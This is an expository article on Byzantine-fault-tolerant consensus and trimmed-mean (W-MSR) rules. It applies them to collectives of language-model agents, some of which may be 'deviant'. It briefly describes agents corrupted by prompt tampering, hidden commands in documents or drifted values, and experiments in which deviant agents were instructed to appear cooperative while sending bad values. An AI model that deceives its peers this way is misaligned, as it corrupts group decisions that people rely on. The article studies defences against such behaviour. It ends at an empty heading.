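# Byzantine-resilient consensus as protection against deviant agents in AI collectives

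## Agreement among machines when some of them misbehave

Byzantine-resilient consensus is the study of how a group of machines can agree on a value when some of them misbehave in arbitrary ways, for instance by sending false or contradictory messages. It grew out of work on aircraft control in the late 1970s at SRI International, a research institute in California. Engineers there were developing SIFT, a computer that repeated each calculation on several processors so that it could survive the failure of one. They first assumed that the processors could take a majority vote, but gradually realised that this would not work. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) explained why and worked out how many processors a system needs for a given number of faulty ones. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether this result, and the theory that followed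 it, can also protect groups of AI agents.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) describes four language-model agents that must decide how many workers to schedule per shift in each of three roles. Each agent is a program that feeds instructions and incoming messages to a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) and acts on the reply. All four read the same brief, and each also has one private fact about the coming week. They exchange estimates for ten rounds, and the median estimate for each role becomes the decision.

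All of Gao's agents cooperate, but an agent could fail to do so for several reasons. It might make an honest mistake. In a second task, Gao planted two descriptions of the same contract in different units, and an agent that counts the contract twice will report too high a number. Somebody might tamper with the agent by rewriting its instructions or hiding a command in a document it reads. Or its values might drift, because it carries notes from one session to the next or because its developer has trained it further, until it pursues something other than the group's purpose.

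The other three agents see only messages. Since every agent holds a different fact, honest estimates differ too, and an unusual number may come from a deviant or from the one agent that knows about a large new order. A deviant can also give convincing reasons for a bad number. In their experiments for *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) instructed the deviants to sound cooperative and did not tell the honest agents which peers to distrust.

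### The vocabulary of the theory

A member of a group has a Byzantine fault if it may behave in any way, including lying and colluding, whatever the cause. *Byzantine Agreement*, a set of lecture slides (Blanton, 2026), lists a bad bit in memory, a program bug and a malicious process as possible causes. The corresponding notion for AI collectives is a deviant agent, one whose messages depart from what the protocol or the group's purpose requires, whether through error, drifted values or intent. An honest agent follows the protocol but may still be mistaken. Here, *n* is the number of agents in the group and *f* is the largest number of deviants a method is designed to tolerate.

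A good protocol has three properties. Agreement means that all honest agents end with the same value, or with values as close together as the designer wishes. Agents that always answer "zero" would meet this condition, so theorists add validity, which ties the result to the honest agents' starting values. Validity usually requires the agreed value to lie in the honest range, the interval between the lowest and highest of those starting values. Liveness means that the group reaches a decision.

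Definitions of validity vary, which matters when reading experiments. Berdoz and colleagues count a result as valid only if it equals some honest agent's initial proposal. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, call a consensus "valid" whenever the honest agents all end with the same value, so their definition requires only agreement.

In synchronous rounds, all agents send their messages, wait until a known deadline and read what has arrived before moving on, so an agent can notice when a message is missing. Equivocation means sending different messages to different recipients in the same round. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) points out that a deviant can equivocate over point-to-point links but not over a broadcast that everyone receives.

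### Why one liar among three is too many

The word "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger and must decide together whether to attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors. The paper reduces this to the problem of one commander sending an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If every member of a group has an opinion, the group can run a procedure that meets these conditions once per member, with each taking a turn as commander. All honest members then have the same list of opinions, so they reach the same result when they combine it by a majority vote or a median.

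Three participants cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. The argument below follows Pease and colleagues' 1980 proof, restated for agents.

Agent C holds a number, either 10 or 20, which agents A and B need. If C is honest, every other honest agent must record C's true number. If A and B are both honest, they must record the same number for C, whatever C does. A protocol here is a fixed set of rules that determine what an honest agent sends and finally records, given its starting value and everything it has received. Suppose some protocol meets both requirements, using any number of rounds of messages. We can then compare three possible runs of it.

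| Who deviates | What happens | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| B | C is honest and holds 10. B sends A exactly what an honest B would send if C were telling it 20. | A records 10, because C is honest. |
| A | C is honest and holds 20. A sends B exactly what an honest A would send if C were telling it 10. | B records 20, because C is honest. |
| C | C treats A as it would if it held 10, and treats B as it would if it held 20. A and B are honest and report accurately what they hear. | A and B record the same number. |

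One can construct the three runs together, round by round, because what each agent sends depends only on earlier rounds. A receives the same messages from B and C whether B or C is the deviant. It applies the same rules to those messages, so it records 10 in both cases. By the same reasoning, B records 20 whether A or C is the deviant. When C deviates, the honest agents A and B therefore record different numbers, and the protocol fails.

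The proof holds for any number of rounds and any set of rules, however clever. A more capable model in A's place would do no better, because the messages A receives do not contain the information needed to tell whether B or C is lying. The proof also shows that an honest majority is not enough, since two of the three agents are honest throughout.

The impossibility result for three agents extends to larger groups. If a protocol let six agents tolerate two deviants, three agents could use it to tolerate one. Each of the three would simulate two of the six, running both members' rules and passing messages on their behalf. A single deviant would then corrupt at most two simulated agents, which the protocol tolerates by assumption. Since no protocol lets three agents tolerate one deviant, the six-agent protocol cannot exist either. The same argument applies to any group that can be split into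 three parts of at most *f* members each, which includes every group of three to 3*f* agents. Tolerating *f* deviants therefore requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 agents, which means at least four agents for one deviant, seven for two, and ten for three.

Pease and colleagues also showed that 3*f* + 1 agents suffice, so the bound is exact. With four agents and one deviant, two rounds are enough. Each agent sends its value to the other three, then relays what it heard. Every agent now has three reports of each other agent's value, one direct and two relayed. It adopts the value that at least two of them share, or a default if all three differ. When the source is honest, at most one relay can be false, so at least two of the three reports give the true value. When the source is the deviant, the other three agents relay honestly, so they all hold the same three reports and reach the same result. Pease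 and colleagues state explicitly that their algorithm need not reveal the faulty processors.

With more deviants, the procedure repeats inside each relay step, and the number of messages rises steeply. By Lamport and colleagues' formula, ten agents guarding against three deviants may need 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to distribute a single agent's value. Later algorithms need far fewer messages.

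Three generals cannot tolerate a traitor even if they need only approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues considered a version of the problem in which the loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the commander's chosen hour if he is loyal. If three generals could solve this version, they could also solve the original. The commander would encode "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock, and the lieutenants would compare notes once to settle on an order. Approximate agreement is attractive because the method is simple, since agents can discard extreme values and average the rest, but it does not reduce the number of agents required.

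### Networks, rounds, signatures and clocks

So far every agent could message every other directly, but in many systems messages have to pass through intermediaries, which may be deviant. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement despite *f* deviants is possible if and only if the group has more than 3*f* members and the network's connectivity is at least 2*f* + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal cuts the network apart. If several agents communicate only through one coordinator, removing it cuts everyone off, so the connectivity is 1 and the group can tolerate no deviants, however many members it has. Dolev's condition applies to two-way links, and Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, note that it does not carry over unchanged to one-way links. Simple averaging rules, in which agents do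 not relay one another's messages, place stronger demands on the network.

Exact agreement also takes time. With up to *f* deviants, it needs at least *f* + 1 rounds in the worst case, and Dolev and Strong (1983) proved that no choice of message format or protocol avoids this. The same minimum holds even when faulty members simply stop rather than act maliciously, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains. Randomized protocols can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, although an unlucky run may still take *f* + 1.

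Signatures make the biggest difference to how many deviants a group can tolerate. A digital signature is data attached to a message that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. In the run where B deviates, B has to pretend that C told it 20, which it cannot do without C's signature on 20. If C itself signs both 10 and 20, A and B can expose it by showing each other what they received. With signatures and synchronous rounds, a protocol of Dolev and Strong lets one sender distribute a value reliably in *f* + 1 rounds, in a group with any number of deviants. When every agent brings its own starting value, the honest agents must still be in the majority, since deviants can sign false values of their own. The limit is then *n* = 2*f* + 1, which *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives as the optimum for this setting.

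This matters for AI collectives because software agents can easily sign messages, and Gao's agents already sign their requests. A shared transcript that all agents read has a similar effect because it rules out equivocation, so the run in which C deviates cannot occur. Berdoz and colleagues work under this restriction. The three-agent argument therefore does not apply to a system that guarantees either signed messages or a shared transcript. However, neither feature ensures that a message is true. Pease and colleagues noted that a faulty processor with an authenticated channel can still lie about its own value.

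All these results assume that an agent knows how long to wait. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, removed that assumption. In their model, messages always arrive, but after delays of any length, and the processes have no synchronised clocks. They proved that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one process may silently stop, because the others cannot tell a stopped process from a slow one. Their proof starts from a state in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that some order of message deliveries always leads to another such state, so the group can go on for ever without deciding.

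Liveness fails here, meaning that honest agents may never reach a decision, but the theorem does not force them to disagree. The paper that proved it suggests two ways around it: more realistic assumptions about timing, and a protocol that finishes with probability 1 instead of certainty. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) takes the first approach. It assumes that delays are bounded only from some unknown moment onwards, and presents protocols whose honest members never disagree, however late the messages, and reach a decision once the network settles down. Under this assumption, signatures no longer reduce the number of agents required, which returns to 3*f* + 1.

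Deadlines are hard to set for language-model agents because their response times can vary with the length of their reasoning and the load on the servers that run their models. If the deadline is short, a slow honest agent counts as one of the *f* deviants the protocol can tolerate. Dwork and colleagues warned that a badly chosen deadline could soon cause every processor to be counted as faulty. If the deadline is long, a single silent agent can delay all the others.

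### Agreement is not correctness

Within these limits, the guarantee covers every possible behaviour of up to *f* deviants, including behaviour nobody has thought of, and it requires no diagnosis of what went wrong with them. But the honest agents must execute the protocol exactly. An ordinary program does this, while a language model that has only been prompted to cooperate may not, so Berdoz et al. and Anand and Pappas both treat the transfer of the theory to such agents as an open question for experiment.

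The guarantee also does not ensure that the agreed value is true or the agreed policy good. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from bringing about a "bad plan", but declined to define one. As a partial substitute, they argued that a small number of traitors can tip a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither option could be called bad. This is reasonable if the opinions of loyal generals are a fair guide to what is wise, but the mathematics does not ensure that they are. They also acknowledged that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless readings, and that a solution can ensure only that every processor uses the same reading.

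Gao's staffing task shows that agents can agree on an answer that is far from correct. Suppose the brief implies 10 workers and four private facts, one per agent, add 2, 3, 1 and 2 more. The agents open with 12, 13, 11 and 12, but the right answer, counting all four facts, is 18. Every honest starting value is too low, so a protocol that keeps the result within the honest range cannot reach 18. Gao built some of the roles this way. When agents exchanged only numbers, 8 of 240 groups ended both accurate and in agreement; when they also exchanged explanations, 220 did. In the task with the duplicated contract, 37 of 240 numbers-only groups agreed on a wrong answer. None of these groups contained a planted deviant.

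A designer who relies on the theorems must also choose *f* in advance, and their guarantees hold only up to that number of faults. Engineers can estimate a sensible *f* from failure rates when processors break down independently, but the estimate is much harder for AI agents. A deviant might win over others, so that the number of deviants grows while the group deliberates. It might depart so slightly from the group's purpose that its messages look like those of an honest agent with an unusual fact. Agents built on the same model may also all go wrong at once for the same reason. The question is whether a guarantee about a limited number of arbitrary faults still protects a collective whose deviants are numerous, subtle or correlated.

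## The trimmed-mean update rule

Agents that estimate a price or a staffing level can end with slightly different numbers. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985; published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1986) defines this weaker goal precisely. Each member starts with a real number, and the designer picks a tolerance ε, as small as desired. The honest members must stop with values that lie within ε of one another and, for validity, within the range of the honest members' starting values.

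This validity condition is stricter than the one in many exact-agreement protocols, which constrain the result only when all honest members start with the same value. Decentralized Thoughts (2022) gives the example of honest inputs that differ slightly but all lie between 3.99 and 4.01. The older condition would permit any output, while approximate agreement requires an output within that range. Engineers have used approximate agreement to synchronise clocks and combine sensor readings, and blockchain services use it to merge price reports from several sources.

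In each round of Dolev and colleagues' method, every member sends its current value to all members, including itself, and fills in a default for any value that doesn't arrive. It sorts the *n* values and discards the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, where *f* is the maximum number of deviants. Its new value is the average of the lowest remaining value and every *f*-th value after that. Only deviants can send different values to two honest members, and the spacing of the selected values limits how far those differences can push the two members' averages apart.

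If *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values at least halves in each round. The exact divisor is ⌊(*n* − 2*f* − 1)/*f*⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. With one deviant to guard against, four members divide the gap by 2 and ten members divide it by 8. Dolev and colleagues also proved that no other averaging function whose result always stays within the honest range can guarantee a larger divisor in a single round of this kind.

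Members do not know how wide the honest range is, so they cannot tell directly when to stop. Each one takes the spread of all the values it received in the first round, which is at least as wide as the honest range, and calculates how many rounds would shrink that spread to ε. With four members, honest values between 0 and 8 and a tolerance of 0.01, ten rounds are enough. A deviant that reports 100 raises the estimate to 14 rounds, and one that reports a million raises it to 27. *SoK*, a survey of approximate agreement by Ghinea and Liu-Zhang, points out that deviants therefore control the running time, and describes a later protocol that prevents this.

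Approximate agreement is also possible when messages have no delivery deadline, a setting in which Fischer and colleagues had shown that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement. Each member waits for *n* − *f* values from the current round instead of all *n*, so deviants cannot stall it by staying silent. Dolev and colleagues' protocol for this setting needs *n* ≥ 5*f* + 1 members. Later protocols in Ghinea and Liu-Zhang's survey need only 3*f* + 1.

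### The weighted version, step by step

Researchers call this family of rules mean-subsequence-reduced, or MSR. The name lists the operations in reverse order, since an agent first reduces the list by cutting its extremes, then selects a subsequence of the rest, and then takes the mean. The best-known descendant is weighted MSR, or W-MSR. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed it in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013) for groups in which each agent receives messages only from certain others, called its neighbours. In every round, an honest agent *i* takes three steps.

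1. It receives its neighbours' current values and sorts them.
2. It compares them with its own value. If more than *f* of them are strictly higher, it discards the *f* highest. If *f* or fewer are higher, it discards all of those. It then does the same with the values strictly lower than its own.
3. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones it kept.

Step 2 is the trimming filter. As a formula, the update is

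xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ(t) · xⱼᵢ(t), summed over every j in Kᵢ(t).

Here xⱼᵢ(t) is the value that agent *j* sent to agent *i* in round *t*, and xᵢᵢ(t) is agent *i*'s own value. The set Kᵢ(t) contains agent *i* and the neighbours whose values remain after filtering. The weights wᵢⱼ(t) add up to 1, and each must exceed a fixed positive number, because agents may never converge if their weights shrink towards zero. The simplest choice is equal weights, so an agent that keeps *k* of its neighbours' values gives each of them, and its own value, the weight 1/(*k* + 1).

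W-MSR differs from the older MSR rule mainly in how an agent treats its own value. An MSR agent discards its own value if it is among the *f* highest or lowest, even though an honest agent knows that this value does not come from a deviant. A W-MSR agent always keeps its own value, and it averages all the values left after filtering rather than only a selection of them. Its designer may also give some neighbours more weight than others.

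### Four agents and a deviant that sends 100

Suppose four agents can all message one another, with *f* = 1 and equal weights. Three are honest and start at 0, 4 and 8. The fourth is deviant and sends 100 to everyone in every round.

If the honest agents average all four numbers, each gets (0 + 4 + 8 + 100)/4 = 28. In the next round they average three 28s and another 100, which gives 46, and the round after that gives 59.5. Their distance from 100 shrinks by a quarter each round, so their values converge to the deviant's 100. LeBlanc and colleagues note that under linear averaging rules generally, a single agent can lead the others to any value it chooses by never changing its own value.

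With the trimming filter, the first round goes as follows.

| Own value | Values received | Discarded | Averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 8, 100 | 100 | 0, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0, 8, 100 | 0 and 100 | 4, 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 0, 4, 100 | 0 and 100 | 4, 8 | 6 |

The agent at 0 discards no low values because it receives none below its own. In the second round, the agent now at 4 receives 6, 6 and 100, drops the 100 and moves to (4 + 6 + 6)/3 = 5.33. The two agents at 6 each drop the 100 and the 4, keep the other's 6 and stay where they are. After the next round the agents are at 5.78, 6 and 6, and the group settles at 6.

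Without the deviant, the three honest agents would settle at 4, their average, whether they trimmed or not. The deviant moved the result to 6, even though no honest agent ever included 100 in its average. Each agent may discard at most one value from each end. At the top they all discard the deviant's 100, so they keep the honest 8, but at the bottom two of them discard the honest 0. Sending a million would have had the same effect as sending 100, and sending −100 would have pulled the group to 2.

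### Why the result stays in the honest range

An honest agent's filter removes every number above *M*, the highest current honest value, and every number below *m*, the lowest. Only deviants can send a number above *M*, and at most *f* of the agent's neighbours are deviants, so the agent receives at most *f* such numbers. The filter removes them all because they are the highest numbers on the agent's list and exceed its own value, which is at most *M*. The same reasoning applies to numbers below *m*.

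All the values the agent then averages lie between *m* and *M*, so its new value does too. This holds for every honest agent in every round, so the honest agents never leave the range of their initial values. A deviant's value can pass the filter only if it lies between honest values, but it can still bias the result within that range.

This proof requires only that each honest agent have at most *f* deviants among its neighbours, whatever the network or the total number of agents. However, agents can stay in the range without ever agreeing. Suppose a group consists of two honest agents, at 0 and 8, and one deviant, with *f* = 1. The deviant reports 0 to the first agent and 8 to the second. The first discards the 8 from its honest peer, the second discards the 0, and neither ever moves. Both stay inside the honest range but never agree, which is how the impossibility result for three agents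 appears in W-MSR.

### Why the gap shrinks

The honest agents converge if there are at least 3*f* + 1 agents on a complete network, where every agent can message every other. The argument below adapts one from Decentralized Thoughts for a version of the rule in which agents move to the midpoint of the surviving values.

At least 2*f* + 1 agents are honest. When their values are sorted from lowest to highest, let *c* be the value in position *f* + 1. At least *f* other honest values are greater than or equal to *c*, and *f* others are less than or equal to it. An honest agent whose own value is below *c* discards at most the *f* highest numbers it received. Besides *c*, it received at least *f* numbers that are as high or higher, so *c* or an equal number remains. The same argument, applied to the lowest numbers, covers an agent whose value is above *c*. An agent whose value is *c* keeps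 it because agents never discard their own values.

Every honest agent therefore includes *c* in its average, and everything else it includes lies between *m* and *M*. With equal weights, *c* counts for at least 1/*n* of the average, so no new honest value can be higher than *M* − (*M* − *c*)/*n* or lower than *m* + (*c* − *m*)/*n*. Subtracting these bounds shows that the new gap is at most 1 − 1/*n* times the old one. The gap therefore shrinks toward zero over repeated rounds, and because each round's range lies inside the previous one, the honest agents approach a single value.

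For four agents, this argument shows only that the gap falls by at least a quarter each round. In the example it fell much faster, from 8 to 2 to 0.67. A deviant that equivocates can slow the agents down, though it still cannot keep *c* out of anyone's average. If it sends −100 to the agent at 0 and 100 to the other two, their new values are 2, 6 and 6, so the gap falls only to 4.

On an incomplete network, an agent may not be a neighbour of the agent that holds *c*, so convergence depends on which links exist. LeBlanc and colleagues' proof for this case is much harder. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the proof by computer and found imprecisely placed quantifiers in the main theorem and several gaps in the proof.

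### Why the rule suits large groups

An agent that follows W-MSR never has to decide who is deviant. In the example, the agents at 4 and 8 treated the honest 0 and the deviant's 100 the same way, and they reached agreement without learning which was which. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, count this among the rule's main advantages, along with not requiring agents to know the overall network. An agent needs only its own value, its neighbours' values and the number *f*.

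The agents do not need signatures either. They must be able to tell which neighbour sent each message, so that a deviant cannot submit several values in one round, but they do not have to prove to a third party what another agent said. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang show, though, that signatures raise the limit on deviants from under a third of the group to under half, as in exact agreement.

The rule also requires few messages and little computation, and LeBlanc and colleagues describe W-MSR as "extremely lightweight". Ten agents on a complete network send 10 × 9 = 90 messages per round, each containing one number, and each agent sorts a list of nine. The original procedure for exact agreement could need 3,024 messages to distribute a single agent's value among ten agents.

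Dolev and colleagues pointed out that their method has another benefit in groups that run for a long time: it tolerates any *f* faulty members at a time, so the total number that fail over the run can be much larger than *f*, provided that those that failed earlier have recovered. In the version with synchronous rounds, a recovered member can rejoin without reconstructing what it missed, by sending an arbitrary value, collecting everyone else's and averaging as usual.

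Later variants of the rule are more complex but apply more widely. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) builds on one in which agents also relay values over several links. This lets them tolerate more deviants on the same network than if they listened only to direct neighbours.

### What the agents give up

The filter also discards honest values that happen to be extreme. Suppose three honest agents in a staffing task like Gao's estimate that a shift needs 12 workers. The fourth is also honest but knows about a large new order, and estimates 20. If they use W-MSR with *f* = 1, each of the three discards the 20 in every round and stays at 12. The fourth discards one of the 12s, averages the other two with its own value and moves to 14.67, then to 12.89, and eventually converges to 12. The average of the four original estimates is 14, but the group settles on 12 because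 the filter removes the influence of the one agent with important information, even though no deviant is present.

In general, a group that uses these rules cannot expect to recover the average of the honest agents' starting values. Zheng, He and colleagues observe in *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) that MSR-type rules ensure only a result within the range of those values. This is enough if any value in that range is acceptable, as when working sensors give nearly identical readings. The guarantee is weak when the honest values are far apart, because the result may be far from what most honest agents proposed.

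The problem gets worse when agents must agree on several numbers at once. The honest range then becomes the convex hull of the honest proposals, the set of all their possible weighted averages. Methods that keep the result inside this hull ignore many proposals that may be honest. Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation*, argue that the result therefore need not be representative, and show that in *d* dimensions such methods cannot approximate the centroid, the average of the proposals, to better than a factor of 2*d*.

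A simpler method is to trim each coordinate separately. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes this approach for decentralised machine learning, in which agents exchange long lists of numbers. Each coordinate stays within the range of honest values, but the resulting vector can still fall outside the convex hull of the honest proposals. Suppose three honest agents each want one extra worker, each in a different role, and so propose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while a deviant sends (0, 0, 0). With *f* = 1, agents that apply W-MSR to each role separately settle on no extra workers, although every honest agent asked for one.

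The designer must also choose *f* in advance. If *f* is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the example above had a second deviant that also sends 100, while the agents still discard only one value from each end. One of the 100s then survives in every average. After the first round the honest agents are at 28, 37.3 and 37.3, and they continue towards 100. If *f* is too high, agents may discard so many values that they stop influencing one another. With one deviant but *f* = 2, the agents that start at 4 and 8 discard every value they receive from each other and never move.

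Overestimating the number of deviants does less harm in a larger group. Anand and Pappas tested this with 15 honest language-model agents that had to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. They set the filter to discard six values from each end, when there were actually zero, two or four deviants. The honest agents agreed in all ten trials of each setting, compared with six, three and two trials, respectively, without the filter. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the surviving honest values staying close together. Since they measured only agreement, the experiment does not show how much useful information the extra trimming removed.

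Some variants avoid a fixed *f*. In *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied agents that discard a set fraction of their neighbours' values from each end, so agents with more neighbours discard more. In *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures*, Khanchandani and Wattenhofer (2021) assumed that agents know neither *n* nor *f*. Each agent counts the values it received, including its own, discards a third of them from each end, rounded down, and moves to the midpoint of the rest. They proved that the result stays in the honest range and that the gap halves each round, even as agents join and leave, though newcomers with extreme values can widen the gap again. The agents discard up to two thirds of the values they receive even when everyone is honest, and the proof requires that fewer than a third of the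 group are deviants.

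## Which communication networks make trimming work

Trimming can fail even when every agent is honest. Suppose ten agents form two groups of five. Each agent can message everyone in its own group and one counterpart in the other group. One group starts at 0 and the other at 1, and all ten agents use W-MSR with *f* = 1. An agent at 0 receives four 0s from its own group and a single 1 from its counterpart. Because the 1 is the only value above its own, the agent discards it and stays at 0. Every agent at 1 discards its single 0 for the same reason, so the two groups never reach consensus.

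*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes this network for any even number of agents. It looks safe by the older criteria. It has many more than 3*f* + 1 agents, and its connectivity is 5, meaning that an attacker would have to remove at least five agents to disconnect it. Dolev's condition for exact agreement would even allow two deviants.

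Dolev's condition assumes that agents relay messages and can compare versions that arrived by separate paths, but W-MSR agents hear only from their neighbours. Five links run between the groups, but each agent receives messages over only one of them, and its filter removes exactly one value.

### Robustness

LeBlanc and colleagues therefore replaced connectivity with a measure based on individual agents' neighbours. A set of agents is *r*-reachable if at least one agent in it has *r* or more neighbours outside the set. A network is *r*-robust if, for every two non-empty, non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one is *r*-reachable. The two sets together need not include the whole network. A connectivity of *r* guarantees only that the agents in one of the sets have *r* outside neighbours between them, whereas *r*-robustness requires a single agent to have that many.

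In the ten-agent example, every agent has exactly one neighbour outside its group. Both groups are therefore 1-reachable but not 2-reachable, so the network is only 1-robust, which for two-way links means only that it is connected. Pirani and colleagues point out that the gap between connectivity and robustness can be arbitrarily large. For example, two groups of 500 agents linked in the same way have a connectivity of 500 but are still only 1-robust.

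If the agents in the first group are labelled A1 to A5 and their counterparts B1 to B5, adding one link between A1 and B2 is enough to make all ten agents converge. A1 now receives two 1s. It discards one and averages the other with its own 0 and the four 0s from its group, which moves it to 1/6. In the next round, the rest of its group receive that 1/6 and a higher value from their counterparts. They discard the higher value and keep the 1/6, so they start to move too. B2 now receives two 0s and draws its own group down in the same way. The extra link makes the network 2-robust, although its connectivity is still 5.

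### Deviants at the crossing points

A1 and B2 are the only agents with two neighbours in the other group. If both were deviant and never changed their values, the two groups would again fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give a larger example in which the network is 3-robust and the agents use *f* = 2, but only two agents have three neighbours outside their own group. If those two are deviant, they can prevent agreement permanently.

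A network can avoid this if it has more such agents than there are deviants. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network (*r*, *s*)-robust if, for every two non-empty sets with no agent in common, at least one of the following holds:

1. Every agent in the first set has at least *r* neighbours outside that set.
2. Every agent in the second set has at least *r* neighbours outside that set.
3. The two sets together contain at least *s* agents that each have at least *r* neighbours outside their own set.

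The first two conditions are there for sets too small to contain *s* agents. With *s* = 1, the definition reduces to *r*-robustness.

Their main theorem covers deviants that do not equivocate and assumes at most *f* deviants in the whole network (an *f*-total limit). Honest agents using W-MSR then converge to a value in the honest range, whatever the deviants do, if and only if the network is (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust. The repaired ten-agent network meets this condition for *f* = 1, so it tolerates one such deviant in any position.

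To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a network violates it. There are two sets in which at most *f* agents, counted across both sets, have *f* + 1 or more neighbours outside their own set, and each set contains at least one agent with fewer. Let those *f* or fewer agents be the deviants. Start everyone in one set at 0, everyone in the other at 1 and all remaining agents in between, and let the deviants keep their values fixed. An honest agent in the first set receives at most *f* values above its own, so it discards them all and stays at 0. Honest agents in the other set stay at 1 for the same reason.

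The proof that the condition is sufficient is by contradiction. Honest values never leave their current range, so the highest never rises, the lowest never falls, and each approaches a limit. Suppose the limits differ, with the upper at 1 and the lower at 0. After enough rounds, all honest values lie between 0 and 1 or very slightly outside that range. Let one set contain all agents with values close to 1 or above it, and the other all agents with values close to 0 or below it. Since the network is (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust and at most *f* agents are deviant, at least one honest agent in these sets has *f* + 1 or more neighbours outside its own set.

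Say this agent is in the upper set. It receives at least *f* + 1 values from below the set and discards at most *f* low values, so its average includes at least one value from below, which pulls it down. Honest agents already lower cannot rise all the way to the top, because each includes its own value in its average. LeBlanc and colleagues show that if one narrows both sets slightly after each round, together they lose at least one honest agent every time. Eventually one set, say the upper one, has no honest agents left. All honest values are then below 1, which is impossible if the highest approaches 1 from above.

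### A limit for each neighbourhood

In a large network, a limit on the total number of deviants may be unrealistic. The *f*-local limit allows at most *f* deviants among the neighbours of any honest agent, however many the whole network contains. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that (2*f* + 1)-robustness is enough in this case. Some honest agent then has at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours outside its set. At most *f* of them are deviant, so at least *f* + 1 are honest, and the filter cannot remove all of the honest neighbours' values.

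This limit can allow a very large number of deviants. Usevitch and Panagou studied rings in which each agent receives messages from the *k* agents before it, and proved that such a ring is ⌈*k*/2⌉-robust (*k*/2 rounded up) at any size. With *k* = 5 the ring is 3-robust, which is enough for *f* = 1. Suppose it has 1,000 agents and every fifth one is deviant, for a total of 200 deviants. Each honest agent then hears from exactly one deviant, so the honest agents still converge. But if two deviants are adjacent, some honest agents hear from both and the guarantee no longer applies. Agreement may also be slow, since a value needs about 200 rounds to travel around the ring.

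The requirement of 2*f* + 1 is not known to be necessary in every network. LeBlanc and colleagues proved only that the network must be at least (*f* + 1)-robust, but they also showed that 2*f*-robustness can be too little. In their counterexample for *f* = 1, two honest agents, X and Y, each hear from only two others. One of X's sources is deviant and keeps repeating X's starting value. The other is honest and sends a different value, which X discards as the only extreme one, so X never changes its value. Y keeps a different value for the same reason, so the two never agree.

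### Deviants that equivocate

Equivocating deviants are harder to withstand. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) gives the exact condition a network must meet for trimming to withstand up to *f* of them in total. However one removes up to *f* agents and divides the others into three sets L, C and R, of which only C may be empty, some agent in L must have at least *f* + 1 incoming links from C and R combined, or some agent in R must have at least *f* + 1 from L and C combined, or both.

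Suppose a division fails this test, the agents in F are deviant, and agents in L start at 0, those in R at 1 and those in C in between. The deviants send −1 to agents in L, 2 to agents in R, and a value between 0 and 1 to agents in C. An agent in L then receives at most *f* values of −1 and at most *f* values above 0. If the agents that sent −1 are the deviants, all honest values are at least 0, so the agent must not go below 0. If the agents that sent the higher values are the deviants instead, all honest values are at most 0, so the agent must not go above 0. The agent cannot tell which, so it has to stay at 0. Every agent in R has to stay at 1 by the same argument.

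This argument applies not only to trimming but to any rule that keeps agents in the honest range and calculates an agent's next value only from its current value and the ones it has just received. No such rule can work on a network that fails the test, however it averages the values. Vaidya and colleagues also proved that a simple trimming rule works on every network that passes, so trimming works wherever any rule of this kind does.

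The condition implies that *n* must exceed 3*f* and that each agent needs at least 2*f* + 1 incoming links, but a network can meet both requirements and still fail. In one example from Vaidya and colleagues, seven agents must tolerate two deviants, and each agent hears from five of the other six. If two particular agents deviate, the remaining five can split into a pair and a trio that never agree. Seven agents would be enough if each heard from all six others.

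If messages have no delivery deadline, the condition requires 2*f* + 1 links instead of *f* + 1. Each agent then needs at least 3*f* + 1 incoming links, and *n* must exceed 5*f*, as in Dolev and colleagues' original method for this setting.

LeBlanc and colleagues restated the result for equivocating deviants as a requirement that the network be (*f* + 1)-robust after the deviants are removed. A (2*f* + 1)-robust network always meets this requirement, under both the *f*-total and *f*-local limits. A designer who does not know whether deviants can equivocate can therefore aim for (2*f* + 1)-robustness.

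### What robustness costs

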